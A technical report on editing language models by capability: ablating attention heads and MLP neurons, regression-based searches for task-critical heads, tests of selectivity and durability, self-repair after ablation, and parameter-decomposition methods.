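# Editing Language Models by Capability: Adding and Removing Behaviours as Separate Units, and How Edits Interfere

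## What counts as a separable capability

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. It consists of weights, usually billions of numbers, which training adjusts all together. The model uses the same weights for arithmetic, translation, writing code and everything else it does, and nobody assigns a block of them to any one job. Some researchers nevertheless treat a model's behaviours as separate parts, and try to delete or add one as a programmer deletes or adds a function.

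In this line of work, a capability is the ability to perform a type of task, such as arithmetic. Researchers measure it by a score on a test set. "Behaviour" is a broader term that covers capabilities as well as habits such as swearing or gaming a test.

Much of the practical interest in separable capabilities comes from dangerous knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, point out that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. A developer with one indivisible model must give virology to everyone or to no one. If virology were removable, the developer could give it to a vaccine laboratory and withhold it from the general public. Developers can already do this by training a separate model for each group of users on differently filtered data, but one training run per group is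 too expensive for the largest models. Repair is another motive, and perhaps a more common one. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) is motivated by the need to update the same model repeatedly when retraining is costly.

### The parts that an editor can reach

Most current language models are transformers, and the usual way of describing their parts comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"), and each part adds its output to the vector. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives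 the update for one token at layer *l*, leaving out details such as normalisation, as

*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *f*(*l*)

where *h* is the token's vector, *a* is the output of the attention part and *f* the output of the MLP part. Researchers call the running sum *h* the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts it into probabilities for the next token.

The attention part has several heads that work in parallel, each adding its output to the stream. Heads move information from one token's position to another's, while the MLP part processes each position independently, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes. The MLP's intermediate values are its neurons, and a model has far more neurons than heads.

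Because the outputs add up, a head can be ablated simply by setting its output to zero, which removes one term from the sum. But every later layer takes its input from the same stream, so ablating a head slightly changes the input to all of them. Signals in the stream also have to overlap (superposition) because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

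Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. The gradient gives, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning continues this process from a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A LoRA adapter reduces the resources fine-tuning needs by freezing the original weights and training only a small addition to each chosen weight matrix, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA addition of rank 8 has 65,536. Many adapters can share one base model, though Roland and colleagues caution that an adapter may be too small to learn a capability on the scale of a model's original training.

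### Facts, capabilities and steering

Editing a fact changes one stored association, such as which city the model names as a country's capital. Editing a capability changes whether the model can do a whole type of task. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish capabilities such as mathematical reasoning and code generation, which need coordinated computation across many components, from facts, which need only retrieval.

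Steering changes a model's output without changing its weights. It adds a value to the residual stream while the model runs, and the effect lasts only as long as the value is being added. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a 303-million-parameter model so that raising a single entry of the residual stream made it produce text about California. Anyone who has the weights can run the original model by leaving the steering out.

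This report covers capability editing and discusses fact editing only where it shows how weight edits work or fail. Ablation experiments are included, even when researchers zero an attention head only while the model runs, because deleting that head's output weights would have the same effect permanently.

### Four tests of separability

A module is a subset of parameters that can be added or removed to change one behaviour without changing the others. This definition contains at least four requirements, and a method can meet one while failing another.

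Researchers check selectivity most readily, meaning that removing the part hurts the target and little else. Bair and colleagues zeroed five of the 784 attention heads in Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 60.5 points, while its average on four general benchmarks fell by 1.0. Other capabilities are harder to remove selectively. *SCALPEL* (2026) describes low-rank weight edits that remove 24 capabilities, one at a time, from a model of about one billion parameters. The edit against translation lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 57.5% and left perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, at about 11. The edit against "language generation" lowered accuracy from 100% to 77.8% and raised perplexity from 11 to 51. This wider damage was probably unavoidable, since nearly everything a language model does involves generating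 language.

Neuroscientists use a stricter version, double dissociation: damage to one region impairs function A and spares B, and damage to a second region does the reverse. This guards against the possibility that A is merely more fragile than B. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, apply this standard and find that the result depends on what counts as a part. In small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, one version of the network scored 0.00 on their index of double dissociation when they assigned whole neurons to two of the tasks. When they allowed the parts to be directions running across many neurons, the index rose to between 0.37 and 0.47. So a network may contain modules that a search over single neurons misses. These figures may not hold for language models, where Saha and colleagues judged their decomposition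 by whether it retrieved similar sentences, a weaker check than damaging a task.

A part is transferable if adding it to a model that lacks the behaviour produces the behaviour there. This is a stricter requirement than removability, because everything the part depends on must be transferred with it or already be present in the new model. Bair and colleagues cite one success, by Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), who located small sets of neurons critical to a fine-tuned skill and grafted them into models without the fine-tuning.

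Edits are composable if they work together as well as they do singly. Whether they do depends heavily on how the separable parts were made. Roland and colleagues built removable modules into a model during training and could enable several at once without loss of performance. For edits to ordinary models, *Composable Interventions for Language Models* reports that fact editing, unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge) and compression interact, and that their order substantially affects the outcome.

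A removed behaviour should also stay removed, a property called durability. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a model that lacks the mechanism for a task from one that merely performs poorly on it. Both can get the same low test score, but light retraining often reveals the difference. If the capability comes back after a few examples, most of the machinery was still there. Roland and colleagues fine-tune each edited model on 512 sequences of the removed material, about half a million tokens, and record the best score it reaches. With enough data, any model can learn virology, even one that never saw any, so a fair test compares the edited model with one trained without the material and given the same retraining.

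### Necessary without being sufficient

The five mathematics heads clearly pass the test of selectivity, but they are necessary rather than sufficient for mathematics. In a preliminary experiment, Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others, and the model performed quite poorly.

The reason is clearest in Llama-3.1-8B, where two heads account for most of the damage. Removing them lowers the GSM8K score by 35 points. Earlier work on arithmetic had already described both heads, one of which attends mainly to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Without them, the sum fails because the numbers don't reach the part of the network that adds them and produces the digits. Removing the two heads is therefore enough to break arithmetic, but moving arithmetic into another model also requires the part that does the adding.

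Ablation alone can miss a mechanism as well as overstate its role. If a network holds two copies of a mechanism, either copy is sufficient and neither is necessary, so removing one changes nothing that a test would detect.

A subject can also be detectable in a model without being removable. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, identified a question's academic field from a model's activations with over 85% accuracy. But among 939,008 MLP neurons in three models, they found none that met their threshold of 60% of its activity being for a single field.

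### Reading a table of edits and effects

Selectivity is easiest to judge from a table with one row per edit and one column per capability. In the invented example below, each edit is meant to remove one capability, and each entry is the resulting change in a test score, in percentage points.

| Edit (invented numbers) | Arithmetic | Code | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove arithmetic | −50 | −1 | 0 |
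| Remove code | −2 | −40 | −1 |
| Remove Spanish | 0 | −1 | −60 |

This is what a modular model looks like. The diagonal entries, where an edit meets its own target, average −50, and the six others average less than one point of damage. Compare a second invented model:

| Edit (invented numbers) | Arithmetic | Code | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove arithmetic | −50 | −5 | −1 |
| Remove code | −25 | −40 | −2 |
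| Remove Spanish | −30 | −35 | −60 |

The two models have identical diagonals, so they would look equally modular if a researcher reported only the damage to each target. The off-diagonal entries measure leakage, the effect of an edit on behaviours it did not target, and here they average about −16.

These effects need not be symmetric. Removing code lowers the arithmetic score by 25 points, but removing arithmetic lowers the code score by only 5. This suggests that arithmetic depends on components the code edit removed, while code depends little on those the arithmetic edit removed. The bottom row shows a different kind of failure, in which the "Spanish" edit has removed something that every capability uses. Bair and colleagues found real cases, which they call universal heads. Switching off one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code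 and 38 on general benchmarks, and often made the model repeat itself.

An off-diagonal entry can also result from how the capabilities are tested. In two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues found single attention heads whose removal lowered scores on both WMDP (a benchmark of hazardous knowledge) and MMLU (a broad test of academic subjects) to about the level of guessing. Both tests are multiple-choice, so the heads most likely handled that format rather than the knowledge being tested.

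Armstrong and colleagues have published tables of this sort. They switched off the 2% of MLP neurons most selective for English, code, Spanish or Chinese, and subtracted the damage from switching off the same number of random neurons, because any large ablation does some harm. The tables were almost perfectly diagonal. But switching off the code neurons also lowered scores by 16 to 24 points on a mathematics test, which had not been one of the columns, so a diagonal table is evidence of separation only among the capabilities it includes.

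### Why a trained model might not come apart

The main reason to doubt that capabilities are separable is that developers train networks on inputs and outputs, without regard for the mechanisms in between, as Cloud and colleagues put it. Many different settings of the weights give the same loss, and the loss does not favour those that keep capabilities separate.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same image of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked, and the other came from ordinary training. In the Picbreeder network, changing one particular weight smoothly opens the skull's mouth. Comparable changes in the trained network mostly distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues liken the trained network to spaghetti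 code, with one function copied into several places and tangled with unrelated ones.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, then tested how this affects later changes to a network. A network built by hand can compute *y* = |*x*| with a single weight that sets the slope on both sides of zero, whereas a network trained from scratch usually handles the sides separately. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly fine-tuned both kinds on positive *x* only, towards a new slope and back again, and checked how the outputs for negative *x* had changed. The hand-built networks forgot substantially less, although too large a jump in slope could break them as well. All of this evidence comes from toy networks, and the idea that representations in large language models are similarly tangled remains a hypothesis.

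However, there is also evidence that models separate capabilities by domain. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Disrupting the 0.1% of neurons most important to one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain (language, formal, physical or social reasoning) and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. They suggest that interference may cause this separation. When two computations share neurons, learning one disturbs the other, so a network that keeps them apart would learn better. If that is right, training on outputs alone can produce modules without anyone intending it. Their experiments establish the separation but do not test its cause.

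Armstrong and colleagues reach a more restrictive conclusion, that such modules form only where the training texts differ at the level of tokens, as Chinese differs from code. This is hard to reconcile with Han's finding that physical and social tasks separated even though both were in ordinary English. The studies used models of different sizes (Armstrong's had at most 7 billion parameters) and chose neurons differently, one by average activity and the other by estimated causal effect. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Armstrong's result is more worrying for anyone hoping to remove dangerous knowledge, because taking virology out of biology seems much more like separating two academic subjects than like separating Chinese from code.

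## Which heads and neurons a capability depends on

Researchers find out what a capability depends on by switching off parts of a model and measuring what stops working. Testing the parts one at a time is slow. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and each test runs the model through a set of questions. A search that tests every head, removes the one whose removal lowers the score most, and repeats until it has removed five takes about 5,100 runs. Bair and colleagues get a similar result from about 100 runs. They switch off about twenty random heads in each run, then use regression to identify which heads were responsible for the low scores.

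### Switching off random groups of heads

Suppose we test four heads in a model that scores 80 when intact. It still scores 80 with heads 1 and 2 off, and with heads 1 and 4 off. It scores 50 with heads 2 and 3 off, and with heads 3 and 4 off. We haven't turned off head 3 alone, but the score drops only in the two runs without it, so the natural conclusion is that head 3 contributes 30 points and the others contribute nothing.

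But these scores would fit equally well if heads 2, 3 and 4 were worth 15 points each and head 1 did harm, so that removing it added 15 points. With 1,024 heads and only 100 scores, infinitely many explanations fit. Bair and colleagues choose among them by assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much to any one task.

Let *N* be the number of heads and *M* the number of runs. A table Φ has one row per run and one column per head, with a 1 where the run switches the head off and a 0 where it leaves the head on. The measured accuracies form a list *y*. The unknown list *x* has one number per head, the change in accuracy that comes from removing it. A Lasso regression finds the *x* that minimises

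(1 / 2*M*) · ‖*y* − (β₀ + Φ*x*)‖² + λ · (|*x*₁| + |*x*₂| + … + |*x*ₙ|)

where *n* runs up to the last head and β₀ stands for the accuracy with every head on. The first term is small when the numbers in *x* reproduce the measured accuracies. The second adds up the sizes of those numbers and multiplies the sum by a constant λ, here 0.01, which pushes most of them to zero or close to it. In the four-head example the sum is 30 for the first explanation and 60 for the second, so the regression returns the first. The last step is to sort the heads and take the five with the most negative coefficients.

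The formula also assumes that effects are additive. Φ*x* sums the effects of the heads that are off, so it has no term for two heads whose joint removal does more damage than the sum of their separate removals. Bair and colleagues treat such interactions as noise, on the grounds that removing the heads they find does lower the score. They also compared their method with ProxySPEX, which estimates interactions. On mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the five heads ProxySPEX found lowered the score by 41.9 points, and removing the five found by the simpler regression lowered it by 41.1. ProxySPEX used 500 runs over three layers, while the regression used 300 over the whole model.

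The approach comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. If *k* of the *N* heads matter, the number of measurements needed grows roughly as *k* log(*N*/*k*) rather than in proportion to *N*. The mathematics search in Llama-3.1-8B uses 100 runs. In each, 2% of the heads are switched off and the model answers 100 problems from GSM8K. Choosing the heads independently at random would leave about 13% of them on in every run, and therefore untested. The preferred version of the method balances the choices so that every head is off about equally often, in this case twice. Two observations per head is very little, and it can work only because the important heads have large effects.

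Regression needs about one-fiftieth as many runs as the full search, but only if good settings are already known. The full search used 5,120 runs to find five heads whose removal lowered the GSM8K score by 55.4 points. Testing each head once and removing the five with the largest effects lowered it by 47.9 points after 1,024 runs, and removing the heads chosen by regression lowered it by 48.4 points after 100. To find good settings, Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs, each with 1%, 2% and 5% of the heads switched off, and keeping the combination that does the most damage. Trying every combination takes 1,800 runs, more than testing every head once.

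### What five heads remove

The experiments cover three Llama and three Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and four behaviours: mathematics, writing short programs (the MBPP test), swearing and rhyming. The table gives the score before and after removing the five heads found for each behaviour, averaged over three repetitions of the search.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
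|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | 32.2 → 25.3 | 100 → 27.0 | 41.6 → 8.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | 46.2 → 35.8 | 100 → 64.0 | 67.3 → 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | 58.4 → 46.7 | 100 → 20.0 | 65.5 → 47.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | 53.6 → 4.6 | 100 → 78.2 | 29.2 → 11.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | 37.6 → 2.7 | 100 → 38.8 | 38.9 → 11.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | 36.0 → 0.0 | 100 → 67.4 | 56.6 → 26.5 |

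None of these removals lowered the average score on four general benchmarks by more than 3.7 points, and none of the mathematics removals lowered it by more than 1.3. As a control, Bair and colleagues removed five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B. This lowered the GSM8K score by 6 points, with wide variation between draws, and every other test score by less than 3.

The mathematics result is the most convincing because it holds on a second test. In the 8B model, disabling the heads found with GSM8K also lowered the score on a set of plain sums by 60 points, and disabling the heads found with the sums lowered the GSM8K score by 37. The two heads that read the numbers in a sum account for most of the GSM8K damage, so the remaining three add little. The tests don't agree in the 1B model, where disabling the five GSM8K heads lowered the GSM8K score by 23 points but the sums score by only 2. Those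 heads therefore probably handle something about word problems rather than arithmetic.

Code is much less localised in the Llama models than in the Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-8B the score drops by about 12 points, and even the full search of 5,120 runs found a drop of only 20. The regression therefore doesn't explain the small drop, since neither search found a set of five heads that accounts for most of that model's coding ability. The Qwen scores' fall to exactly zero is suspicious, because the models may still be able to program but no longer put their answers in the form that the test accepts.

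The swearing test has a similar problem. It counts the profanities in a model's answers to twelve prompts that ask for swear words. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head accounted for about 82% of those profanities. A model that had started to refuse these requests would score as low as one that had lost the words, so the result describes a behaviour and is little evidence of what the model knows.

Bair and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that larger models localise their capabilities more strongly. From smallest to largest, the Llama models lose 69%, 62% and 52% of their mathematics score, and among the Qwen models the 7B model loses the largest share.

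### Universal heads and hazardous knowledge

The regression identifies heads that matter to a task, whether or not they matter to anything else, so it sometimes returns universal heads, whose removal damages nearly everything. Bair and colleagues found twelve of them across five of the six models, all in the first two layers. They removed these heads from the lists by hand before measuring selectivity, which partly explains why the experiments above showed little damage on general benchmarks.

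Without one of its universal heads, Llama-3.1-8B answered every MBPP problem with the same function, which checks whether a number is prime. Another universal head in that model attends almost entirely to the beginning-of-text token. The name "universal" is a little too broad, because removing the head that lowered the mathematics score by 81 points had almost no effect on the average score for swearing and rhyming.

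The WMDP results are the most discouraging for anyone who wants to remove dangerous capabilities. Removing the five heads the regression found in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the biology score from 72.5% to 72.0%, chemistry by 3.2 points and cybersecurity by 2.6. Testing the heads individually did not produce large drops either. Bair and colleagues also found no counterpart in this model to the multiple-choice heads of the smaller Llama models. The weak result fits the distinction between computation and stored knowledge, since doing sums can depend on a few heads but recalling many separate facts about viruses may not.

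The list of heads also changes with the number of runs. With 100 runs, the regression recovered on average a third of the five heads that ranked highest when Bair and colleagues tested each head in Llama-3.1-8B individually. With 300 runs, it recovered just over half, and the drop in GSM8K score rose from 41 to 52 points. They attribute the low overlap to only two heads mattering much, which leaves the remaining places to heads of small and similar importance. That is plausible, but even for the top two, agreement was only 50% with 100 runs and 67% with 300. A list of "the five mathematics heads" is better understood as one or two reliable entries and several doubtful ones, and even the reliable heads are necessary but not sufficient for the capability.

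### Heads whose removal helps

Researchers can use the same kind of search to look for heads that make a model worse. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, tested three models of about 3 billion parameters on four benchmarks. For every model and benchmark pair, they removed each head in turn and shortlisted the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried all 175 combinations of one, two or three of those heads, chose the best using one set of questions, and measured the gain on another. The separate set matters because the best of 175 combinations will look good on the questions used to choose it.

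All twelve pairs improved. The largest gain was in arithmetic for SmolLM3, which rose from 70.4% to 83.5% without further training. That is 131 more correct sums out of 1,000, which is hard to attribute to chance. Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.3 points in arithmetic and 5.2 in code. Most of the other gains were between 1 and 3 points, and some of these may be luck. SmolLM3's gain in code, for example, amounts to eight more correct programs out of 500.

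It seems strange that training would leave a head in place that makes the model worse at arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible reason in the form of a very small model that learns two tasks at once. The inputs contain three signals, *U*, *V* and *W*, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In task A the model receives *U* and *V* and should output *bV*, so it ought to ignore *U*. In task B it receives *U* and *W* and should output *aU* + *cW*. The model multiplies each signal by a coefficient and adds the results, and it has no way to know which task it is doing. It therefore has to use the same coefficient for *U*, here called *w*₀, in both tasks. The average squared errors are

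error on A = *w*₀² + (*w*₁ − *b*)²

error on B = (*w*₀ − *a*)² + (*w*₂ − *c*)²

The coefficients *w*₁ and *w*₂ each affect only one task, so training can set them to their ideal values, *b* and *c*. Both tasks share *w*₀, but they need different values of it. If *a* = 2, task A has no error at *w*₀ = 0 and task B has none at *w*₀ = 2. Training minimises the sum of the two errors, *w*₀² + (*w*₀ − 2)², by setting *w*₀ = 1, which leaves each task with an error of 1. Removing whatever supplies *w*₀ sets it to 0. The error on task A then falls from 1 to 0, while the error on task B rises from 1 to 4. The sum rises from 2 to 4, which is why training did not produce this solution.

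The small model has three heads, and each can contribute to every coefficient. Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a small random start puts nearly all of each coefficient into a single head. Training could in principle have spread *w*₀ evenly over all three, and then removing one head would not isolate it. Each head's contribution to a coefficient is roughly a product of four weights, so it grows faster the larger it already is. The head whose contribution starts slightly larger supplies the coefficient before the others have grown. Which head this is is random and independent for each coefficient. Removing the head with *w*₀ is useful to task A only if that head holds neither *w*₁ nor *w*₂, which has probability (2/3)² = 4/9.

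The proof assumes a network far simpler than a language model, in which the signals are supplied ready-made and do not mix. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that it explains the gain in SmolLM3. If it does, some other task should get worse when arithmetic improves. They could have tested this fairly easily, but their results table gives only the score on the task they were trying to improve. If the explanation is right, the heads they removed are not defects, and a developer who deletes one makes the model better at one task and worse at another.

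### From heads to neurons

Attention heads are large units, and a capability might have its own neurons without having its own heads. An early attempt to delete a capability at this finer level was selective pruning, which *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) groups with the unlearning methods that need no training. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, gave each neuron the score

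score = (average activity on the forget set) / (average activity on the retain set + ε)

where activity is the absolute value of the neuron's output, the forget set might be computer code and the retain set general text. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. They deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores in the damaged model, and repeated. Unlike the regression on heads, this requires no search through ablated models, because a neuron's activity is visible whenever the model runs.

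In OPT-6.7B, the largest model Pochinkov and Schoots pruned, removing about 35% of the accuracy on code also removed 5% of the accuracy on general text, and removing about 80% also removed 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text. In OPT-1.3B, deleting MLP neurons worked much better than deleting individual units inside attention heads. The largest gap between damage to code and damage to text was 60 points for MLP neurons and 28 for attention units. In Pythia-1.4B, both gaps were about 46 points. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the models differ because of dropout, the practice of switching off random units during training, which may make individual neurons more specialised. OPT's developers used dropout and Pythia's did not.

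Pochinkov and Schoots got poorer results from deleting whole heads than from deleting either kind of smaller unit. The later success with five heads used a very different method, which may explain the different result. Pochinkov and Schoots chose parts by how active they were, and a head that copies one number to the right place can be crucial without being especially active. They did not know whether pruning had removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text in the format of code. They also did not retrain the pruned models to see whether coding ability came back, a test that later work on unlearning made standard.

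### Languages separate, school subjects mostly do not

Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar measure to MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, with four domains at a time instead of two. A neuron's share for a domain is its average activity on that domain divided by the sum of its average activities on all four. A neuron that is equally active on all four domains has a share of 25% for each. They call a neuron selective if its share for one domain exceeds 60%. They left out the most active 0.1% of neurons because removing those damages everything, much as removing a universal head does.

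They ran the analysis on two sets of domains. In the first set, which was English, code, Spanish and Chinese, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons were selective. The second set was quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. In that set, no neuron reached the threshold, and 99% of neurons had a top share below 39%.

They used these shares to choose which 2% of neurons to switch off for each row of their damage tables. They measured damage to languages in nats, the unit of a language model's training loss. When the loss rises by one nat, the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.7. After subtracting the effect of the random control, the average damage to the targeted domain was 1.8 nats in the smallest model, 2.2 in the middle one and 3.4 in Mistral. The average damage to the other three domains was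 close to zero. In the most extreme case, removing Mistral's Chinese neurons raised the loss by 8.6 nats on Chinese and 0.013 on English. The increase on Chinese corresponds to a fall in probability by a factor of about 5,000.

Most of the Chinese and Spanish neurons were in the final layers, where the model converts its internal state into words. The models may therefore still have understood Chinese after the removal and mainly lost the ability to write it. Worse prediction of Chinese text could result from losing either ability. Asking the damaged models questions in Chinese and letting them answer in English would help to distinguish the two.

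The contrast between languages and school subjects is less absolute than Armstrong and colleagues suggest when they call the subject tables flat. Removing the neurons for a subject lowered accuracy on it by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model, and accuracy on the other subjects by 3 to 8 points, assuming accuracy was reported on a scale from 0 to 1. An edit that does this much damage to other subjects is not usable, but it is somewhat selective. The effect on the target subject was at most 2.4 times the effect on the others, while the ratios for languages started at 37 to 1. These ratios are only roughly comparable, because the study measured multiple-choice accuracy for subjects and loss on running text for languages.

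Their explanation is that training on Chinese text repeatedly adjusts weights that English text hardly uses, whereas questions about cells and questions about equations share most of their vocabulary and syntax and so adjust the same weights. They did not train any models to test this. Their closest evidence is that removing the Chinese neurons lowered Llama-3.2-3B's GSM8K score by 10 points but did not lower Mistral's, which they attribute to a presumed difference in how much Chinese mathematics the models had been trained on. A difference of that size is weak evidence, because each test had only 150 problems and the scores are noisy. Removing random neurons from Qwen, for example, raised its score by 5 points. The damage from removing code neurons was larger and appeared in all three models, so it is much harder to dismiss as noise.

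### Why an ablation can mislead

All of these studies infer what a part does from how the model behaves without it. This inference is difficult partly because setting an output to zero can put the model in a state that no text would produce. A head's output is usually a typical value plus a variation that depends on the text, and later layers were trained with that typical value present. If performance falls when the output is set to zero, the head may have carried information about the task, or the later layers may simply be receiving input unlike anything in training.

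Setting a head's output to zero can give a misleading picture of what the head does, as Rushing and Nanda (2024) show in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Before a transformer converts its final vector into predictions, a normalisation step divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves everything that remains larger than before. In a small model, Pythia-160M, they found a head in the last attention layer that supported the correct word, yet setting its output to zero sometimes raised that word's score. They recommend replacing a head's output with something more typical than zero, such as its average output or its output on an unrelated text.

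Bair and colleagues checked whether the choice of zero matters in one case. Replacing the outputs of the five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B with their averages lowered the GSM8K score by 36 points, and setting them to zero lowered it by 41, so the mathematics result does not depend on the choice of zero. They report no such check for code or swearing. Armstrong and colleagues use zero throughout, and their control, which sets random neurons to zero, may disrupt the model too little to be a fair comparison. Neurons selective for Chinese are by definition unusually active on Chinese text, so setting them to zero probably changes the model's internal state more than setting random neurons to zero does, whatever the neurons are for.

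The other difficulty can cause the opposite error, in which an important part looks unimportant because later parts of the model make up for its absence. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is turned off, another often compensates. This happens even in models trained without dropout, which teaches a network to cope with missing units.

Rushing and Nanda measured how much later parts of a model compensate when a single head is removed. Every possible next token has a score, called its logit, and a head can directly raise the correct token's logit through what it adds to the residual stream. If a head contributes 0.5 in this way, removing it should lower the logit by 0.5 without compensation. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3. Across a million tokens of ordinary text, they found compensation for many heads, in models of several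 families and sizes. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Some of this compensation comes from the normalisation step and from neurons that partly cancel what earlier heads have written, rather than from backup mechanisms. The normalisation step made up for roughly 30% of a removed head's direct effect in many layers, though Rushing and Nanda warn against taking the figure as precise. As an example of cancellation, if a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the pair contributes 0.3. Removing the head leaves the neuron with nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Other cases look more like true redundancy, in which a later head does a job because no earlier head has done it. Rushing and Nanda present this explanation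 as speculative and note that some basic kinds of head do not seem to have such a replacement.

Compensation is tolerable when the goal is to find the most important heads, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when the measured effect is only a fraction of the true one. It is a more serious problem when a search finds nothing. If two heads hold copies of the same mechanism, performance drops only when both are removed. In the mathematics search on Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 runs and 2% of the heads off in each, a given pair has about a 4% chance of ever being off together. Testing heads one at a time would also miss the pair. The search for hazardous biology heads may therefore have failed because the knowledge is spread over much of the model, or because several heads can each retrieve it. These experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

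## Dividing the weights themselves into components

Attention heads and neurons are easy to switch off because the architecture defines them as separate parts, but they may be the wrong units for editing. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that one function can be spread over several heads or layers.

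Suppose a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in small contributions to the weights of forty neurons across three layers, and every one of those neurons does other work as well. Ablating neurons will either leave some of the fact in place or damage the neurons' other work. Parameter decomposition attempts instead to find lists of such contributions, each with one number for every weight in the network and zero for most of them. Subtracting the list for this fact from the weights would remove the fact and leave the neurons' other work alone.

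### Writing the weights as a sum

Braun and colleagues call their method Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It writes a trained network's weights θ as a sum of components, *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ, each with as many numbers as the network itself. Infinitely many sets of components add up to θ, and most are useless. A single component equal to the whole network reproduces it perfectly and divides nothing. One component per neuron also adds up correctly, but almost every input would need a great many of them. APD therefore trains the components to reduce three losses at once:

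faithfulness loss = average over all weights of (θ − (*P*₁ + … + *P*ₙ))²

minimality loss = *D*(output of the network, output using only the *k* most important components)

simplicity loss = sum of |*s*|^*p* over the singular values *s* of the components in use, with *p* between 0 and 1

*D* measures the distance between the two outputs. APD chooses the *k* components separately for different inputs, using gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. The singular values of a matrix measure its strength in each independent direction in which it acts, and an exponent below 1 makes the penalty smaller when that strength is concentrated in few directions. With *p* = ½, the penalty is 2 for a strength of 4 in one direction and 4 for a strength of 1 in each of four directions.

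Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. The first represents its inputs in a layer with fewer dimensions than inputs, so the inputs have to share directions (superposition). The second computes more functions than it has neurons, and the third spreads such functions over more than one layer. APD recovered the known mechanisms in all three with a small error, including those that spanned layers. A search over heads or neurons could not have found these mechanisms, because they did not correspond to individual heads or neurons.

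APD is difficult to scale. Splitting a network of 28 million weights into ten thousand components would mean training 280 billion numbers. APD also needs the right value of *k*, which nobody knows for a real model, and gradients often predict poorly what would happen if a component were absent.

### Rank-one parts and random masking

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) changed all three of these features. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. Each part reads a single direction from its input and writes a single direction to its output. Like a LoRA addition, a part needs far fewer numbers than the full matrix. SPD can use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for overlapping mechanisms. A mechanism that spans several layers has to be assembled afterwards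 from parts that tend to be active together.

SPD also drops *k*. A small trained network predicts, for each part and each input, an importance *g* between 0 and 1. During training, SPD multiplies each part by a random mask

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) · *r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with *g* = 1 always stays at full strength. A part with *g* = 0 may end up at any strength from nothing to full, and the output should stay the same whatever the draw. Predicting *g* = 1 for everything would satisfy this condition trivially, so another loss penalises high importances.

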